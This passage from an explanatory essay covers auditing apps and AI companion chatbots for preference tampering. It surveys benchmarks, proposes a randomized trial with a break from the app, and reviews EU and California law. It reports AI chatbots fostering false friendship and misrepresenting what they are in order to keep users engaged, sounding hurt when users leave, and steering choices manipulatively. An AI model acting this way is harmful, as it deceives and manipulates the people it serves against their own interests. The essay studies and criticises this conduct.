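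An auditor can also run simple tests of how easy a product is to leave. They can count the steps needed to turn off notifications, end a streak or close an account, and have a test user say goodbye to a chatbot and record the reply. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interests instead of their own. A companion that sounds hurt when somebody logs off would be an example.

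*Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), by the campaign group European Digital Rights, goes further and proposes presuming a design unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. Such a rule would be easy to apply, because anyone can see whether a feed has an end. But an endless feed could teach somebody about jazz, so a missing cue is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of tampering.

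### What the benchmarks measure

Chatbot researchers have automated some of this work with benchmarks, which run the same tests on many models. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers cut these to 500 by using automated ratings and selecting for variety. Each of 25 chatbots replied once to every message. Another model then marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

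In one test of encouraging learning, a student asks why a statistic called adjusted R-squared keeps falling as they add variables, and wants help working it out rather than an explanation. A chatbot that suggested adding random variables to a small dataset and watching what happened got full marks, while one that explained the answer got zero. The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 62%.

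The average for avoiding value manipulation was 42.1%, the highest of the six, but the test is narrower than its name suggests. The imaginary user has an odd value, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, and must choose between that and something conventional, such as more money. A chatbot loses points for steering the user towards the conventional option. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values so that they wouldn't trigger the models' safety rules. But a friend might also lose points for asking "Are you sure?", a question that could help someone judge what they want. The test also couldn't detect a system that changed a person's tastes over three months.

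*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for dark patterns, which are designs that push people to act against their own intentions. The researchers gave 660 prompts to 14 chatbots and used three language models to judge the replies. A reply counted as "user retention" if the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. On average, 77% of replies to the relevant prompts did this, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke this behaviour, so it will be much less common in ordinary use.

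Newer models did about as badly. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 40 of them with a larger set of prompts and found user retention in 72.4% of tests in Chinese and 75.2% in English. The prompts and judges differed from those in the original benchmark, so the slightly lower figures don't show an improvement. Kirk's trials give some reason to treat friendliness as a warning sign, but neither benchmark measures whether users stayed longer.

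A single reply also can't show what a chatbot does when the user pushes back. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user for up to six exchanges with each of ten recent chatbots. In one conversation, a student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and outline. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student insisted, it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

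ImpactBench includes criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench. The ten chatbots showed the desirable behaviours in 72.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 45.8%, though these figures aren't comparable with the original scores. Across all the criteria for learning, they avoided undesirable behaviour, such as doing the work for the student, 16.3% of the time. They avoided soliciting further interaction in 1.7% of the conversations that tested it. A criterion that nearly every conversation fails may be too broad. A tutor who says "Try the next one and tell me what you get" is also inviting further interaction. The simulated users were also demanding, putting what reviewers judged to be significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 71% of the conversations they checked.

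*AI Watchdog* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence because it uses real participants. They might, for example, plan a trip with a chatbot that tries to manipulate them at set points. After each attempt they make a choice, so the researchers can see whether the manipulation worked. This is a good way to test whether a chatbot can push someone towards a particular hotel, but it doesn't show whether their tastes are different a month later.

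Benchmarks are useful for spotting problems early and comparing versions of a model. But Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to try to maximize the scores on their benchmark, and call for randomized trials of how these behaviours affect people.

### A trial with a break in it

To find out whether users end up with an interest of their own, an auditor could run a trial lasting about four months:

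1. **Before joining.** New users describe their tastes, take a short test on several subjects and say what they would be glad to become interested in. Existing users wouldn't do, because the app has already influenced them.
2. **Weeks 1 to 12.** A computer randomly assigns each person to the app's usual policy or to the twin. The auditor publishes the choice of comparison policy in advance, since it affects what counts as influence.
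3. **Weeks 13 to 16.** Everybody stops using the app.
4. **Week 17.** Everybody gets the same feed, with equal amounts of each kind of content and no record of what they watched before.

Because the feed in week 17 has no memory, any remaining difference between the groups comes from the people and not from what the recommender has learned about them.

During the break, participants would keep a weekly diary of what they listened to, read, attended and practised, and what prompted it. The diary should cover a dozen subjects, because asking only about jazz would remind people of jazz. It should also distinguish interest in a subject from scrolling, because somebody who spends the break watching whatever comes up on a rival video app has found a substitute for the app but isn't pursuing an interest.

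Participants would then retake the knowledge test without the app's help. They could also each write three questions for a professional musician, which people who know jazz could rate without being told which policy each participant had used. "Why does the drummer go quiet when the bass solos?" reflects closer listening than "What's your favourite song?"

The trial should track liking and wanting separately. After randomly chosen sessions, people would rate how much they had enjoyed themselves. At random moments when they weren't using the app, they would rate their urge to open it. The auditor could also find out how much people would have to be paid to give up the app for an evening, because people don't always know how much they want something. If that price keeps rising while enjoyment falls, the app is probably becoming harder to put down without becoming better.

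The auditor would ask people before they join, at the end of the break and after they return whether they approve of the change. The answer from the break is the most useful because people give it while away from the app. It should come from the final week, when any initial irritation has had time to pass. Participants would also see which clips the app had shown them and why, so they could judge how their tastes had changed, though even then their approval wouldn't be conclusive.

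Finally, the auditor would check whether tastes had drifted towards whatever is cheapest or most profitable to supply. A simple measure is:

drift = Σ (share of viewing under usual policy − share under twin) × profit per hour

Suppose the company's own short clips earn it 6 cents an hour and licensed concert films earn it 1 cent. If the usual policy moves 10% of viewing from concerts to clips, the drift is 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 cents for every hour watched. This may happen because the clips are better. But if people still choose them over concerts in week 17, when both are equally available, their tastes have shifted toward what earns the company more. The auditor would then examine the reward and the launch decisions to see whether profit contributed to the shift.

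### Auditing Finley's app

Four explanations of Finley's new enthusiasm are worth separating. The app may have cultivated an interest without tampering. It may have tampered and left people easier to hold, or tampered and cultivated an interest as well. Or Finley may hardly have changed, and the app may simply be showing more jazz. Each predicts a different pattern among people like Finley:

| Test | Cultivation only | Tampering only | Both | Only the feed changed |
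|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much jazz the twin recommends | About as much | Much less | Much less | About as much |
| Jazz elsewhere during the break | Continues | Mostly stops | Continues | No more than before joining |
| Knowledge and questions | Improve | Barely change | Improve | Barely change |
| Liking and wanting | Rise together | Wanting outgrows liking | Rise together | Neither changes much |
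| Approval during the break | Glad | Regret, or relief at the break | Glad of the jazz, perhaps not of the method | Indifferent |
| Leaving the app | Easy | Hard | Easy, while it costs the company little | Easy |
| Choices in week 17 | Jazz | Whatever is hardest to stop watching | Jazz | Same as before joining |

Real results would be messier. Suppose 400 people with no opinion on jazz get the usual policy and another 400 get the twin. By week 12, 22% of those on the usual policy watch at least an hour of jazz a week, compared with 8% of those on the twin. In the last week of the break, 9% and 4% are doing something with jazz on their own, such as going to concerts. (All these numbers are invented.)

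The usual policy therefore led 14 more people in every hundred to watch jazz, but only 5 more to pursue it without the app. If the 5 are among the 14, roughly a third of the extra jazz watchers have an interest of their own. The auditor has to count everyone in each group, because looking only at people who took to jazz would confuse the app's effect with the traits of people who take to jazz.

If the reward also has no term for learning or regret, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the company tampered with people's preferences, and that about a third of the people it turned into jazz watchers gained an interest anyway. From the results on wanting, regret and leaving, the auditor could tell whether the other two-thirds had become easier for the company to keep as viewers or had just been passing the time.

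It's harder to judge Finley's case alone, because nobody can rerun the same three months with the other policy. Suppose Finley keeps going to concerts throughout the break. Of the nine people in every hundred who do this, about four would also have done so with the twin. If the usual policy put nobody off jazz, the chance that it made the difference for Finley is therefore about five in nine.

### How many people it takes

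Suppose people rate their urge to open the app from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two policies, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula gives:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 5)² ≈ 392

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. If a quarter of participants drop out or cheat during the break, the auditor has to recruit about 523 per group. Testing six outcomes instead of one makes a false alarm more likely, and a strict correction for that raises the original 392 to about 605. These numbers are manageable, well below the 4,965 people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

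Harm to a small minority is much harder to detect. If the policy affects only a vulnerable 2% of users, and the auditor can't identify them before recruiting, each group needs about 19,600 people to include 392 who are vulnerable. That is enough only if the auditor can identify them afterwards from their answers or records. Otherwise, the auditor has to compare the averages of whole groups. A 5-point effect on 2% of people moves a group's average by only 0.1 points, and detecting that takes about 980,000 people per group.

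Auditors therefore have good reason to find out who is vulnerable before they start. This may be possible because a policy that treats some users differently must depend on something that distinguishes them. If auditors can use test accounts to find which details trigger the different treatment, they can recruit people who fit that description and again need only about 392 per group.

### What auditors can demand by law

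European law already gives access to some of the evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess risks such as harm to users' mental well-being, pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. Regulators can require an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. Approved researchers can request data to study the risks, and that data could include the results of experiments the company has already run. The services must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users, which could serve as a comparison policy. But the Act gives researchers no clear power to make a company run a new trial or train a twin. It also may not cover private conversations with a companion chatbot, because its platform rules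 apply to services that spread users' content to the public.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or hardship. The ban on manipulation covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so investigators may not have to prove that anybody intended the result. A new love of jazz would hardly count as significant harm, but most cases of preference tampering would be harder to judge. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. These powers could help in auditing a chatbot, but probably not Finley's video app.

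The Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would ban any trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whereas the Digital Services Act's similar rule covers only platforms. The Commission could investigate widespread violations itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The rules would apply a year after the law came into force.

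Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects such decisions, so a company that manipulated people into watching for another hour could break the law without selling them anything. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would also let users turn off addictive features. Press reports on an earlier draft, summarized in Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), suggested that the proposal would cover AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong use.

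Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and another on children's safety, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But much of the evidence relevant to tampering isn't visible in an app's design. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models driven by engagement. If so, regulators who look only at buttons and menus will keep finding new versions of the same problem, so they should also ask to see the reward the system is trained to maximize.

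California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and is narrower. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue, which may expose internal documents. Before passing the law, legislators removed independent audits and a rule against unpredictable rewards, both of which would have helped an auditor looking for tampering.

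So the law helps most with documents and existing data, and least with the trial with a break. For now, researchers would have to run such a trial with a company's cooperation, or pay volunteers to stop using the app, without access to a twin.

### Privacy, cost and paternalism

An audit that tracks whether people go to concerts and asks about their urges could intrude more than the app does. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) notes a similar trade-off in audit logs, which improve accountability but create privacy risks. Much of the evidence doesn't require personal data. An auditor can read a reward function, train a twin inside the company and run test accounts without learning anything about a real user. For the trial, volunteers can record their own activities in diaries that the company never needs to see. However, people willing to give up an app for a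 month may be the least attached to it, so the trial could underestimate how hard it is to leave.

Cost is a serious objection for small companies. Paying participants $50 each would cost about $39,000 for a trial with 392 people in each group, about $2 million with 19,600, and about $98 million with 980,000. A sensible regulator would start with documents and test accounts, and ask for a trial only if an app was very large or had already given cause for concern. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that its Digital Fairness Act package could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That estimate covers far more than preference tampering, but it suggests that $2 million isn't much to spend on checking an app with hundreds of millions of users.

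The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction isn't a recognized disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction. It also objects that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might count too. ITIF is right that heavy use isn't addiction, and the evidence on chatbots has the same gap. But the audit doesn't need a diagnosis, because it tests whether people want the app more while enjoying it less, whether they regret the change once they are away from it, and whether they can leave. A gripping novel would mostly pass these tests because it comes to an end.

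Critics could also object that using the knowledge test imposes a teacher's idea of a good life. Many people watch jazz videos to relax and don't want to learn what the drummer is doing. This objection is fair, so a low score alone shouldn't count against an app. A low score does matter when the company says it is helping people develop an interest, or when users said at the start that they wanted to learn.

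From the opposite side, Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights, complains that the EU's proposal still leaves too much to users. An off switch is little use to people who don't realize that a feature is affecting them, or who have come to want it. The trial could test this by giving a random group the feature switched off, with the option of turning it on. If most of them leave it off and are glad to, while people who start with it on rarely turn it off, the company should make off the default.
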